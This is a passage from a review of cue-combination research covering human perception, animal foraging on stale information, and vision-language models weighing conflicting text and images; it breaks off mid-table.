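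Averaged over six observers, thresholds were lower with both senses than with one by a factor of 1.425, very close to the predicted 1.414. But this factor compares performance using both senses to the average for the single senses, and observers whose senses differed in precision could also beat that average by ignoring the worse one. Alais and Burr therefore also compared each observer's performance using both senses to their performance using the better sense alone. The gain was statistically clear for the group, but for only two of the six observers individually.

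Hearing was also at a disadvantage because the only cue to the click's position was the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. This made localization about six times less accurate than in normal hearing, so sound captured sight only when the blob was blurred over about 60 degrees. Alais and Burr estimate that about 10 degrees of blur would be enough with natural hearing. Even that much blur is a severe distortion of vision, which is why people rarely notice sound capturing sight in everyday life.

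### Access to the separate cues

When the experimenters asked at the end, none of the four participants in the ridge experiment said they had noticed the conflicts. They may still have had access to the seen and felt heights but not compared them, or they may have retained only the combined height.

Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, investigated this with an odd-one-out task. Participants had to pick out one of three objects when the other two were identical and had cues that agreed. For example, two ridges look and feel 55 millimetres high, while the third looks 58 and feels 52. For someone who gives sight and touch equal weight, the third ridge also averages 55, so they could detect it only by using the 3-millimetre difference in sight or touch alone. The experimenters ran the task with sight and touch, and with two visual cues, the texture of a slanted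 surface and binocular disparity (the difference between the images in the two eyes).

Within vision, participants often missed odd surfaces that they could have found by using one cue and ignoring the other, because they lost information when they combined the cues. The loss was smaller between sight and touch, and Hillis and colleagues concluded that fusion is mandatory within a sense but not between senses.

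That conclusion is probably too strong. *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* (Hospedales and Vijayakumar, 2009) points out that if people kept only the average of the two cues, they would miss the odd object however far apart its cues were, as long as the average stayed the same. In the data, participants missed it only over a limited range of mismatches. The paper concludes that people fuse cues more readily within vision than between senses, and it explains the results by modeling an observer who also judges whether the cues belong together. For such an observer, a large mismatch is a sign that the object is the odd one.

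There is direct evidence that people keep separate estimates for sight and sound. In *To integrate or not to integrate*, participants saw lights and heard sounds from different places and had to report the position of one or the other. Their answers depended strongly on which one they were asked about. If they had fused the two into a single position, they would have given the same answer to both questions.

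### Larger conflicts

Ernst and Banks kept their conflicts below 11% of the ridge's height and expected that people might discount one sense if the gap were wider. In *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues separated the cues in space instead. Six observers judged the distance between two parallel surfaces, which they saw in one place and felt up to 90 millimetres to the side. When the two places coincided, observers were nearly as precise as optimal combination would predict. The gain from having both senses shrank as the places moved apart, and at the largest separations observers did about as well as with one sense. A control experiment showed that the senses were not simply worse at the edges of the workspace. Telling observers that what they saw and felt always came from the same object wasn't enough to make them combine the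 cues at these separations.

The change is gradual in other tasks too. Roach, Heron and McGraw (2006), in *Resolving multisensory conflict*, asked people to judge the rate of a signal in one sense while ignoring a conflicting rate in another. As the difference between the rates grew, people gradually shifted from partly combining them to keeping them separate.

Körding and colleagues tested their causal inference model on this kind of change. Nineteen students saw a brief visual pattern and heard a burst of noise, each at one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right of centre. They pressed one key to report where they saw the pattern and another to report where they heard the noise. The experimenters combined every visual position with every auditory one, which gave 25 pairs separated by up to 20 degrees.

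The fitted model had a standard deviation of about 2 degrees for sight and 9 for hearing. An observer who always combined the two would give sight a weight of about 0.95 and hear nearly every sound at the position of the pattern. Participants did hear sounds as closer to the pattern than they were, but this effect weakened as the gap between the two grew. With four adjustable numbers, the causal inference model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies, while a model that always combined the cues explained only 56%. To check for overfitting, Körding and colleagues fitted their model to half of the data, and it still explained 96% of the variance in the other half.

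They also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it came from the same source as a light. People pointed close to the light when they reported one source, but slightly past the sound, in the direction away from the light, when they reported two.

The model explains this by how the researchers sorted the trials, without any repulsion. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. Hearing is noisy, so the sound sometimes seems to come from further right, close to the light, and then the person usually reports one source. The trials with reports of two sources are therefore mostly those in which noise shifted the perceived sound to the left, so the average perceived position of the sound in those trials is left of centre.

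The evidence against always combining is stronger than the evidence against never combining. In *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Rohe and Noppeney, 2015), causal inference explained 82% of the variance in five participants' answers, compared with 79% for never combining and 61% for always combining. Formal model comparison still favoured causal inference, partly because a light shifted the perceived position of a sound more when the two were 13 degrees apart than when they were 20 degrees apart. Brain scans of the same people suggested that early visual and auditory areas mainly represent the separate positions, a region further along represents the fused position, and a later one represents the position that causal inference predicts.

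Deciding whether cues belong together also takes time. In *The role of conflict processing in multisensory perception*, Marly, Yazdjian and Soto-Faraco (2023) measured how quickly 55 people located sounds accompanied by lights. People were slower when the light and sound came from different places, and slowest at intermediate distances, where it is hardest to tell whether there is one source or two. A brain signal associated with conflict was also stronger when the light and sound were apart, but it did not clearly peak at intermediate distances in a second group of 49 people.

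Recent models are more realistic, and researchers make more cautious claims for them. In a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, 15 people each completed 3,000 trials. Depending on the trial, they located a single light or sound, located one of a pair, or judged whether the two came from the same place. Their location estimates were most precise straight ahead and became noisier towards the sides, where the noise levelled off. Using both senses at once also seemed to add noise to each.

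That extra noise complicates tests of the weighting formula, because experimenters use the noise measured for each cue alone to predict how well people will perform with both. If adding a second cue makes the first noisier, a person could combine the cues perfectly and still perform worse than predicted.

*Decoding self-motion* (Sun, Chen and Zeng, 2026) reviews how people judge their own movement from sight and the balance organs in the inner ear. Sun and colleagues point out that weighting cues by their reliability doesn't prove causal inference, because an observer who always combined the cues would do the same. Finding that a cue's influence shrinks as the gap between the cues grows is more informative, but people might produce this pattern by ignoring outliers or by combining the cues in only some trials. They put more trust in experiments that cover a wide range of gaps, change the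 likely source of a cue, and compare several models. They think these experiments show that people take the relationship between the cues into account, but not exactly which rule people follow.

The brain may not explicitly represent whether cues come from one source or two. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* (2025) models perception with detectors that respond when light and sound at corresponding places vary together. The combined output of many of these detectors reproduces the reliability-weighted average.

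### A sense that keeps disagreeing

In most of these experiments, the conflict changed direction at random. If it always points the same way, people tend to recalibrate, gradually changing how they interpret one or both senses until the conflict shrinks. A standard example is the ventriloquism aftereffect. After hearing many sounds paired with lights slightly to the right of their source, people hear sounds too far to the right even without a light.

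Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) propose in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* that causal inference helps to control this learning. If a small conflict persists and the cues still seem to share a source, at least one sense is probably off and needs correcting. A large conflict suggests separate sources, in which case there is no error to learn from. The idea is sensible and fits the theory of biased cues, but the evidence for a link is still indirect. As Sun and colleagues note, repeated conflict could also change how people turn impressions into answers.

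Recalibration makes the senses agree without showing which was wrong. If the light was misplaced, a person who shifts their hearing towards it ends up with both senses agreeing on the wrong position. Agreement between two cues is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if one has been adjusted to match the other.

### The dispute over optimality

Many researchers took the experiments on ridges and blobs as evidence that people generally combine cues optimally. Later tests support only parts of this claim.

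In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with blobs and sounds on 36 people, after registering their plan in advance. They adjusted the blur for each participant until sight and hearing were about equally precise, which made the predicted gain in precision from combining them as large as possible. The gain matched the prediction, but participants gave sight significantly more weight than its reliability justified.

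These two results are compatible, because moderately wrong weights reduce precision only slightly. If both cues have a variance of 1, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the combined standard deviation is 0.71. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise it only to 0.72, and even 0.7 and 0.3 raise it only to 0.76. Meijer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the usual procedures detect wrong weights much more easily than the resulting loss of precision. An experiment that finds the predicted gain therefore shows that people lost little precision through any error in their weights, but not that the weights were right.

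*Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) found no clear gain from combining sight and sound. In the first experiment, 20 people judged whether the second of two signals was to the left or right of the first. On average, they were correct 65% of the time with one sense and 69% with both. But they averaged 67% with their better sense alone, and the difference between that and their score with both was not statistically significant. When sight and sound pointed in opposite directions, participants favoured sight, although they had done about equally well with either sense alone.

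However, the comparison with the better sense is stricter than it looks, because the sense that scored higher may have done so only by chance. Each score is based on 240 trials, so it can vary by about 3 percentage points by chance alone. If someone's true score were 65% with each sense, the higher of the two measured scores would still average about 67%.

The data don't clearly contradict the optimal prediction either. Arnold and colleagues' own statistical comparison found slight evidence that performance with two senses matched that prediction. It found somewhat stronger evidence for probability summation, in which each sense contributes independently to the decision and the brain doesn't weight them by precision. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because their predictions are close. If each sense alone is right 75% of the time, optimal weighting predicts about 83% with both and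 probability summation predicts 80%.

*Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* is about which baseline experimenters should use, and the choice can decide the result. Participants in Arnold and colleagues' experiment clearly benefited from a second sense when compared with the average of their single senses, but not when compared with the better of the two.

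More recent results are also mixed. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), people used sight and touch to judge how heavy objects were. Of 30 participants, 24 were more precise with both cues than with their better single cue. The group's precision improved significantly, but by significantly less than the formula predicts. In *Learning new perceptual skills* (2026), people combined size and binocular disparity, two familiar visual cues to depth, and their precision didn't differ significantly from the optimal prediction. The better result within vision would fit the idea that people fuse cues more readily when they come from one sense, but two experiments with different tasks can't establish that.

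Defenders of optimal combination have mostly replied by pointing to differences in method. Before 2004, Battaglia and colleagues had found that people give sight too much weight when locating things by sight and sound. Alais and Burr listed several differences that might explain why their own results fit optimal combination better. In the earlier experiments, the conflicts always went in the same direction, which could have led to recalibration. Battaglia and colleagues also hadn't reported thresholds for both senses together, so nobody could tell whether precision had improved, which Alais and Burr considered the more stringent test. Finally, Alais and Burr's observers had trained extensively on the sounds and had been asked to imagine a ball hitting the screen, so that they would attend to both senses and treat the sight and sound as one event.

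Meijer and colleagues' experiment largely answers the valid concern about recalibration. They varied the direction of the conflict, told participants a similar story about someone hitting the back of the screen with a stick, and measured precision as well. Participants still gave too much weight to sight. The simulations also weaken the claim that precision is the more stringent test. Precision is better for detecting people who switch between cues, but measured weights are better for detecting people who combine them in slightly wrong proportions.

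The training may matter more. Practice with sounds could teach people how good their hearing is, while untrained people may rely on lifelong experience that sight is usually the better guide to position. If so, people can do what the trained observers did, but by default they behave like the untrained ones. Alais and Burr (2019) still call the optimal model "excellent", but only after the senses have been calibrated against each other.

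*Reliability-Weighted Integration of Audiovisual Signals Can Be Modulated by Top-down Attention* reports that attention can also change the weights. Meijer and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unsure whether the light and the sound came from the same source. If so, the simple formula would be the wrong standard, and an observer using causal inference could have good reason to depart from it.

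Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that "optimal" always means optimal under a particular model, so a failed prediction doesn't refute the wider Bayesian framework. But if researchers can explain every failure by adding a new prior or source of noise afterwards, calling behaviour "optimal" does little to help them predict what people will do next. The narrower claim is better supported that people usually give more weight to the cue that is more reliable at the moment and often gain some precision from having both. Many people, however, trust sight more than they should.

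### Conflicts without a scale

The cue-conflict method works because experimenters know the right answer, can change the noise in one cue without changing the other, and can ask for a judgement that falls between the two. Written cues rarely allow this. No answer lies halfway between print and the logger, so experimenters can't measure a point of subjective equality. They could count how often people choose each, but a 70 to 30 split could come from people weighing both cues every time or switching between them.

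Noise is also harder to control in written cues. An experimenter can make sight a worse guide to a ridge's height by blurring the image, but blurring a printed sentence makes it harder to read without making it less likely to be true. To make a written cue less reliable, the experimenter has to change how often such sentences are right and give readers a way to find that out.

These experiments don't test how people judge authority or honesty. The cues were lights and ridges, so nobody had to decide whether to follow an order. The computer in the ridge experiment did mislead people, but by small amounts that didn't depend on what they believed. A dishonest informant can be accurate for months to earn trust and then lie when it matters most. Past accuracy is then a poor guide to the next statement, and the listener has to consider what the informant stands to gain.

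## Experiments on people and other animals: cues that have gone stale

In the experiments with ridges, lights and sounds, both cues described the same moment. When one cue is older, the observer also has to judge whether it still holds. A cook who throws out milk because the carton has been open for ten days is discounting by elapsed time, which requires knowing only the carton's age and roughly how long milk keeps. If the cook throws it out because it smells sour, that is discounting by evidence of change, which requires a fresh observation but works however old the carton is. Experimenters have studied both kinds of discounting, and some of the results are easy to misread if the two are confused.

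### A target that has moved

In 2007 Anne-Marie Brouwer and David Knill published an experiment in which people picked up two virtual objects with a fingertip, one after the other, and dropped them in a virtual bin. In a third of the trials, the experimenters moved the second object by 1 centimetre while the participant carried the first one to the bin. Participants never noticed the change. The second object stayed visible at the edge of their view the whole time, so they had both a fresh cue to its position and a stale memory of where it had been.

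People began their reaches by aiming between the object's visible position and the position they remembered. When the object stood out clearly from the background, the visible position had a weight of about 0.67 and the remembered position about 0.33, so the finger set off towards a point roughly a third of a centimetre short of the object. The remembered position had more weight when Brouwer and Knill lowered the contrast, which made the object harder to see. Its weight fell as the finger approached the object. In 2009 they reported that people also use remembered positions when they plan pointing movements to targets they can see.

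Using the memory looks like a mistake only in trials where the object shifted. If 0.67 and 0.33 were the ideal weights for two independent cues, the memory's variance was twice that of peripheral sight, and combining the two reduced the scatter of the aim by about 18% compared with peripheral sight alone. Participants got that benefit whenever the object stayed where it was, as it did in most trials, and objects outside laboratories rarely move by themselves. It also makes sense that the memory lost weight during the reach, because only sight keeps supplying new evidence.

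In the experiment, people weighted an old cue by its reliability when they did not suspect that anything had changed. Brouwer and Knill varied the quality of the fresh cue, not the age of the old one, and the shift was too small to be evidence of a change. If the shift had been 20 centimetres, people would presumably have noticed it and stopped relying on their memory, as they should according to the theory of causal inference.

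### A hand that is not where it was last seen

People can also be wrong about where their own hands are. *Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement* describes a trick in which people put their hands into a box and watch them on live video, as if looking straight down at them. The experimenters slowly shift the picture of the hands inwards. To keep their hands in the same place on the screen, people move them outwards without realizing it, and the hands end up 12.5 centimetres further apart than they seem. The experimenters then hide the right hand, and when people reach over to touch it with the left, they miss it.

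When people can't see their hand, they can judge its position from where they last saw it or from proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are. Bellan, Gilpin and colleagues (2015) measured how people's judgements change over time when these cues conflict, in *Untangling visual and proprioceptive contributions to hand localisation over time*. Sixteen people saw their right hand appear to move inwards while it actually moved outwards, so their last sight of it was misleading. After the hand disappeared from view, they repeatedly stopped a moving arrow when it seemed to point at the hand. At first they placed the hand near where they had last seen it, but over time their answers moved towards its true position. The shift came sooner if they closed their eyes before the task.

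The shift is slow and incomplete. In *Where is my arm?*, Bellan, Braithwaite and colleagues (2021) tested 60 people, about half of whom had chronic pain in a hand or arm. Each person judged the position of their hidden hand seven times, once every 15 seconds. The average error was about 101 pixels after the trick, compared with 21 after an accurate video. The error shrank over the seven judgements but never reached zero. One likely reason is that the video had also recalibrated proprioception, so even the fresh cue was inaccurate.

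Teramoto (2022), in *Age-related changes in visuo-proprioceptive processing in perceived body position*, reports an explanation from the first of these studies that is simpler than discounting by elapsed time: the memory of what people saw gets less precise, while proprioception continues. People would then give the memory less weight automatically, without having to conclude that the hand may have moved. This doesn't happen with a line in a notes file, which is as precise after two years as on the day somebody wrote it, so the reader has to consider whether it is out of date.

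Teramoto's own experiment suggests that even this automatic correction can fail. Participants watched the reflection of their left hand in a mirror, which made the right hand seem 12 centimetres from the mirror when it was 19 centimetres away. A cloth then covered the reflection, and they reached for a line with the hidden right hand, either at once or after 15 seconds. The delay reduced the errors of 26 students but not those of 17 people aged 70 to 85. In the older group, those who did worse on a test of fall risk improved less during the delay, although 17 people are too few to establish a link.

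How long the old impression lasts also depends on how the experimenters measure it. In the rubber hand illusion, people see a rubber hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand and begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Sustained rubber hand illusion after the end of visuotactile stimulation* reports that the felt position of the hidden hand stayed shifted for up to 40 seconds after the stroking stopped, while the feeling of owning the rubber hand lasted up to 300 seconds. People can apparently correct their sense of where their own hand is while still feeling that the rubber hand belongs to them.

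The correction doesn't require a wait either. Bellan, Gilpin and colleagues (2017), in *Relative contributions of spatial weighting, explicit knowledge and proprioception to hand localisation*, found that a simple movement of the visible hand immediately gave proprioception more weight relative to sight. The experiment had only nine participants, but it suggests that the slow drift in the other studies reflects people keeping still during the wait as well as the length of the wait.

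### Learning in a world that changes

For evidence of change, researchers mostly use long series of observations and measure people's learning rate, the weight they give to each new observation.

Burge, Ernst and Banks (2008) studied how people gradually correct their reaching when their aim becomes systematically wrong, for example because of new glasses or tired muscles. In most conditions, people recalibrated much as a Kalman filter would.

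In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues published an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green option. In a stable phase, one colour was the better choice throughout. In a volatile phase, the better colour switched abruptly every 30 or 40 trials. People learned faster in the volatile phase, as an ideal observer should, because old outcomes go out of date sooner there.

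This shows that people adjust to how often the world changes, which researchers call its volatility, but not that they recognize individual changes. Foucault and Meyniel (2024) point out in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* that experimenters can infer only an average learning rate from a series of choices. Someone who always learned moderately fast could have the same average as someone who learned very fast after each switch and slowly in between.

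In 2010, Matthew Nassar and colleagues studied individual changes more directly by asking people to predict the next number in a series. The numbers scattered around an average that sometimes jumped without warning. An outcome influenced people's predictions more when it was further from what they had predicted, and less when they had already seen many similar outcomes. Both tendencies match the change-point formula in the theory section, but their strength varied considerably between people. The researchers could explain much of this variation by assuming that people differed in how often they expected the average to jump.

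Expectations about how often the world changes make a large difference. In the theory section's example, an observer with a belief of 10 sees a 14. With the other numbers unchanged, the belief moves to 11.8 if the observer expects a change in 1% of steps, to 13 if they expect one in 5%, and to 13.7 if they expect one in 20%. All three updates follow correctly from the observer's assumptions, so a person who seems stubborn may think the world is steadier than it is.

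Foucault and Meyniel measured the learning rate after every observation. Their 96 participants moved a slider continuously while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. In one task, they used where snowballs landed to estimate the position of the hidden person throwing them. In the other, they saw blue or yellow circles and estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel that determined the colours. Without warning, the thrower could move or the wheel could be replaced.

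When the thrower moved, people nearly abandoned their old estimate. Their learning rate jumped almost to 1 at the first snowball from the new position, then fell again. When the wheel changed, the learning rate rose more gently and was still above its earlier level at the eighth circle. The ideal observer shows the same difference, because a snowball that lands far away is strong evidence of a move, while a single circle is weak evidence of a new wheel. If the old wheel is 80% blue and there is a 5% chance that somebody has just replaced it with one that is 20% blue, one yellow circle raises that probability to only 17%. Two in a row raise it to 46%, and three to 77%. While it is unclear whether the wheel has changed, the best response is to become less certain and give each new observation more weight.

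On average, people followed the ideal closely. Around a change, the group's average learning rate correlated with the ideal rate at 0.99 in both tasks. The estimates correlated with the ideal estimates at 0.96 for the thrower's position and 0.80 for the wheel. The lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday life, where single observations are often ambiguous. Group averages smooth out individual errors, and a correlation would stay high even if everyone's adjustments were too small by the same proportion.

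People don't seem to carry out the full Bayesian calculation. Wilson and colleagues replaced it with a model that runs a few delta rules side by side, each with its own fixed learning rate. The model weights the rules by how probable it is that the last change was recent or long ago, so rules with high learning rates dominate after a surprise and rules with low ones dominate in quiet periods. This mixture fitted people's predictions better than the full Bayesian calculation or any single delta rule did.

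These experiments test discounting by evidence of change under conditions that favour it. Foucault and Meyniel told people in advance that the thrower could move and the wheel could change. Observations arrived at regular intervals, so a person who doubted an old belief had only to wait a second or two for more evidence. Nobody had to decide whether a belief still held after a long gap without new evidence.

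### Learning how reliable an automated aid is

What people have learned about a cue's reliability can also become outdated. A person who has learned that a navigation system is usually right will trust it too much if its maps are no longer updated. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments on how people track changes in an automated aid's reliability.

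The participants, 260 students, classified ships on a display. After they made their own choice, an automated aid recommended a classification, which they could accept or reject. They then learned the right answer. Each time, they also estimated the probability that the aid's next recommendation would be correct. The experimenters changed the aid's reliability without warning. In one condition, the aid was right 90% of the time for 40 classifications, 30% for the next 40, and then 90% again. In others, its reliability alternated between 95% and 55%.

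People's estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and didn't fully reach it, and the aid's most recent success or failure strongly affected them. Two simple learning rules would each produce only one of these effects. A delta rule with a high learning rate would react strongly to the latest outcome, but it would also catch up with a lasting change long before 40 classifications had passed. A rule that weighted all outcomes equally would lag, but it wouldn't give the latest outcome any special influence.

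Strickland and colleagues consider the possibility that people might sometimes recall only the aid's latest performance and at other times rely on something like an average of everything they have seen. After 40 classifications at 90% reliability and 40 at 30%, that average is 60%, twice the current reliability. Mixing the two would produce both patterns, because a person would react too quickly to a single error and be too slow to accept that the aid had become worse.

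The students got immediate feedback on every recommendation, which people often lack outside the laboratory. These experiments therefore test how people respond to evidence of change, as the snowball task does, but here a single outcome is weak evidence. An aid that is right 90% of the time still makes occasional errors, so it takes a run of them to show that something has gone wrong.

### Foraging after a delay

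Foraging animals often face the problem that the snowball task leaves out. A chipmunk may return to two feeding places after a night or a week in which it learned nothing new about either. The psychologists Lynn and Jill Devenport proposed a rule for this situation. The National Science Foundation (1992), which funded their field tests, wrote that as information ages, decisions should depend "less and less on recent outcomes" and more on the long-term average.

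They called it the temporal weighting rule. The value V of a feeding place is a weighted average of what the animal found there on each visit:

V = w₁·q₁ + w₂·q₂ + …

Here q is the amount of food on a visit. The weight of a visit x depends on t, the time that has passed since each visit:

wₓ = (1/tₓ) / (1/t₁ + 1/t₂ + …)

Suppose a chipmunk visits each of two patches twice, an hour apart. Patch A yields 10 seeds on the first visit and none on the second. Patch B yields none on the first and 6 on the second.

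| Time since the second visit | Weight of the first visit | Weight of the second visit | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 90 minutes | 0.375 | 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 24 hours | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Ten minutes after the second visit, the chipmunk should go to B, where it last found food. A day later it should go to A, even though it has learned nothing new. The two visits are then 24 and 25 hours old, so the difference in their ages hardly matters, and the values approach the plain averages of 5 for A and 3 for B.

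A delta rule with a constant learning rate can't produce this reversal. It discounts all past experience at the same exponential rate, so waiting doesn't change which patch has the higher value. Experimenters can therefore run a clean test of discounting by elapsed time by letting animals learn, keeping them away for different periods, and seeing whether their preferences change.

The Devenports published such a test with wild squirrels and chipmunks in 1994. They put sunflower seeds on one feeding stand for a while and then on another for equally long. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2024) summarize the results in *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?*. After a short delay, the animals went only to the stand that had held seeds most recently. After a long delay, they divided their visits about equally, as the rule predicts for two stands with the same average.

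An even split could also mean that the animals had forgotten everything and were exploring at random, so the Devenports ran a further experiment in which one stand was better on average and another had been better most recently. After a delay, the animals preferred the stand that was better on average, and they never went to a third stand that had always been empty. *Dynamic averaging and foraging decisions in horses (Equus callabus)* (Devenport, Patterson and Devenport, 2005) reports the same pattern. Horses returned to the patch that had recently been best when their information was current, and otherwise chose by long-term averages.

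This is sensible if patches go up and down around a lasting average, because the average is then the best guide to next month and yesterday's bad harvest is a poor one. But under the rule, as two experiences age, the older one gains weight relative to the newer one, which would be a mistake after a permanent change. A passenger who learned a new timetable last week shouldn't drift back towards the old one during a month's holiday, however many years the old one was in force.

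The evidence for the rule is also limited to delays of no more than 48 hours. Van Allsburg and Shahan tested rats after much longer delays. In their third experiment, 40 rats could press two levers for food. For 14 days, lever A paid out about nine times as often as lever B, and for the next two days the experimenters swapped the two rates. The rats then stayed in their home cages for 1, 3, 8 or 32 days, with ten rats assigned to each delay. After that, the experimenters offered them both levers again, but without food.

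By the end of the first phase the rats strongly preferred A, but the two days of reversed rewards made them prefer B. They made 34% of their presses on A after a delay of 1 day, 36% after 3 days, 36% after 8 days and 49% after 32 days.

So some of the old preference came back, which no delta rule with a constant learning rate can explain. But the recovery didn't fit the temporal weighting rule either. That rule predicts a rapid rise that gradually levels off towards 80% for lever A, since A had been the better lever on 14 of the 16 days. The rats instead changed very little for a week and ended up indifferent between the levers. Van Allsburg and Shahan also tried a version of the rule with an adjustable exponent on time, which can make recent experience count for more, but it didn't match the pattern after the delays.

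The constant delta rule beat both versions in the overall statistical comparison for this experiment, but this reflects the mix of data more than the rats' behavior. Most of the data came from the 16 days of training, which the delta rule described well, and only four points came from the delays, where it wrongly predicted no change.

The 49% result could mean that the rats were returning to their old preference or that they were losing confidence in both levers. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, tried to separate these explanations by varying what happened before the delay. When A had been the better lever for 14 days without interruption, rats still made about 90% of their presses on it after 32 days. Time alone therefore doesn't make rats forget or start exploring at random.

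In a second group, the levers swapped roles for two days in the middle of training and then swapped back for a week. These rats also kept their preference for A, at about 87%, through delays of up to 32 days. A third group had 14 days in which A was better, followed by two days in which the levers were equally rewarding. Under the temporal weighting rule, these rats' preference for A should rise during the delay, while a drift towards indifference would lower it. Their preference stayed at around 70%, either because neither process was at work or because the two cancelled out.

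Across both papers, waiting clearly changed the rats' preferences only when the better lever had switched shortly before the wait. A tentative explanation is that animals keep trusting old information if conditions have been steady, but trust their latest information less as time passes if they have just seen conditions change. Van Allsburg and Shahan think a successful model would have to link the effect of time to recent volatility in this way. However, the simple versions they considered made nonsensical predictions, and "recent" is hard to define for a rat that spends half an hour a day with the levers and the rest of the day in its cage.

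## Perception experiments repeated on AI models

Researchers can run the cue-conflict method on an AI model almost unchanged, testing it with each cue alone and then with both in conflict. Most of these experiments use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, so the cues are usually a picture and some words. Models are convenient subjects because experimenters can put the same question to a model in dozens of versions, and the earlier versions don't affect its answers unless experimenters include them in its context.

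### Estimating lengths and distances

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on BayesBench, a set of four estimation tasks. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the length of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three tasks, a model got the problem as a picture, as text, or as both. In the text versions, a line was a row of keyboard characters and a path was a description of its course.

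To find out how well a model combined the two, Ma and colleagues took its answers from text alone and from the image alone and averaged them with the reliability formula. They then compared the error of this average with the error the model made when it had both cues:

efficiency = error of the reliability-weighted average / error of the model with both cues

A score above 1 means the model did better than the formula. The published score is the mean of two versions, one of which also uses the right answers to correct for biases and for errors the two cues share.

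GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined the cues poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the image, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range gives an error of 1. If those errors were independent, the formula would give the image a weight of about 0.0025, and even a weight of 0.1 would more than double the error from text alone. When GPT-5 Mini had both cues, its answers still moved with the image, so a model can get the right answer from one cue and then make it worse by using another. GPT-5 Mini was the only model whose step-by-step reasoning the experimenters couldn't switch off completely, which probably explains its near-perfect results with text.

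Llama-4 Maverick did best with both cues in all three tasks, and its error was lower than that of the reliability-weighted average. This doesn't mean it beat the ideal observer, because reliability weighting gives only the best fixed average of two finished estimates. A model that has the picture and the text together can do more than average, for example by using the text to correct its reading of the picture. A more flexible statistical method did predict Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average.

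Many models also gave the image less weight when the experimenters blurred it, at least in the task with two lines. In another variation, closer to the problem of outdated notes, Ma and colleagues added the range of the last ten values to the system prompt. When they deliberately gave a wrong range, the models' errors generally grew, even though the models still received the stimulus itself.

All nine models came out in 2025 or earlier. Newer versions have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 2.5 VL, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. The other four were Llama-4 Maverick, Mistral 24B, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B.

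### The dispute over "blind faith in text"

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) claimed that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". They gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, maths problems and web pages, and paired each picture with text that was correct, false or irrelevant. They also warned the models that the text might be wrong.

When photographs came with false text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. When the picture alone and the text alone led it to different answers, it followed the text 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet did so only 10% of the time, and its accuracy didn't fall. On maths problems, though, Claude Sonnet followed the false text in 29% of such cases and GPT-4o in 49%. "Blind" was therefore too strong a word for the best models of the time, but all of them could be misled. Telling them to concentrate on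 the image helped only slightly.

A model may follow the text rather than the picture because it gives text too much weight, or because the text is easier to use. A sentence can state plainly that a square is blue, while the picture may show a small square half hidden behind other shapes. We can't tell which explanation is right just from how often the model follows the text.

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated a model's preference for text or pictures from how easy it found each one by varying the difficulty of both cues. To make the text harder, they described a square as having the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured each model's uncertainty with each cue alone and then presented both together. All six models followed the text less often as it became harder relative to the picture. The models differed in their balance point, the relative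 difficulty at which they were equally likely to follow either cue. Qwen2-VL followed pictures more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but mainly because it found these pictures easier. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for pictures, since it still followed them when the text was considerably easier.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) turned this idea into a formula that predicts individual answers. They collected 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that support different answers. For example, a photograph shows a clear blue sky, but the sky in the passage is overcast and grey. They made six versions of each picture, from unblurred to severely blurred, and six versions of each passage, with between none and all of its words replaced by random ones. Combining these gave 36 versions of every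 question. The main experiment used four fairly small models that anyone can download.

For each version, the researchers measured the log-odds of the two answers, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the picture's. A value of 0 means the model is undecided, 1 means a 73% preference for the text's answer, and negative values favour the picture. Their formula is

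log-odds with both cues = prior + w(text) × E(text) + w(image) × E(image)

The prior is the log-odds when the model has only the question. E(text) is the change in log-odds when it also gets the passage, and E(image) is the change when it gets the picture instead. If both weights are 1, the formula is the logarithmic form of the rule for multiplying probabilities. In the theory section's example, the note's evidence for print is 0.85 and the code's evidence for the logger is 2.2. The difference of 1.35 in favour of the logger again gives a probability of 0.79. Because the formula works without a scale between the answers, it also suits tests in which agents must choose one or the other.

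Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from the 11 versions in which at most one cue was degraded. They then predicted the models' preferences on new questions in the 25 versions in which both cues were degraded. The table shows R², the share of the variation in preferences that each rule predicted.

| Model | Formula with fitted weights | Both weights fixed at 1 | Follow the more confident cue |
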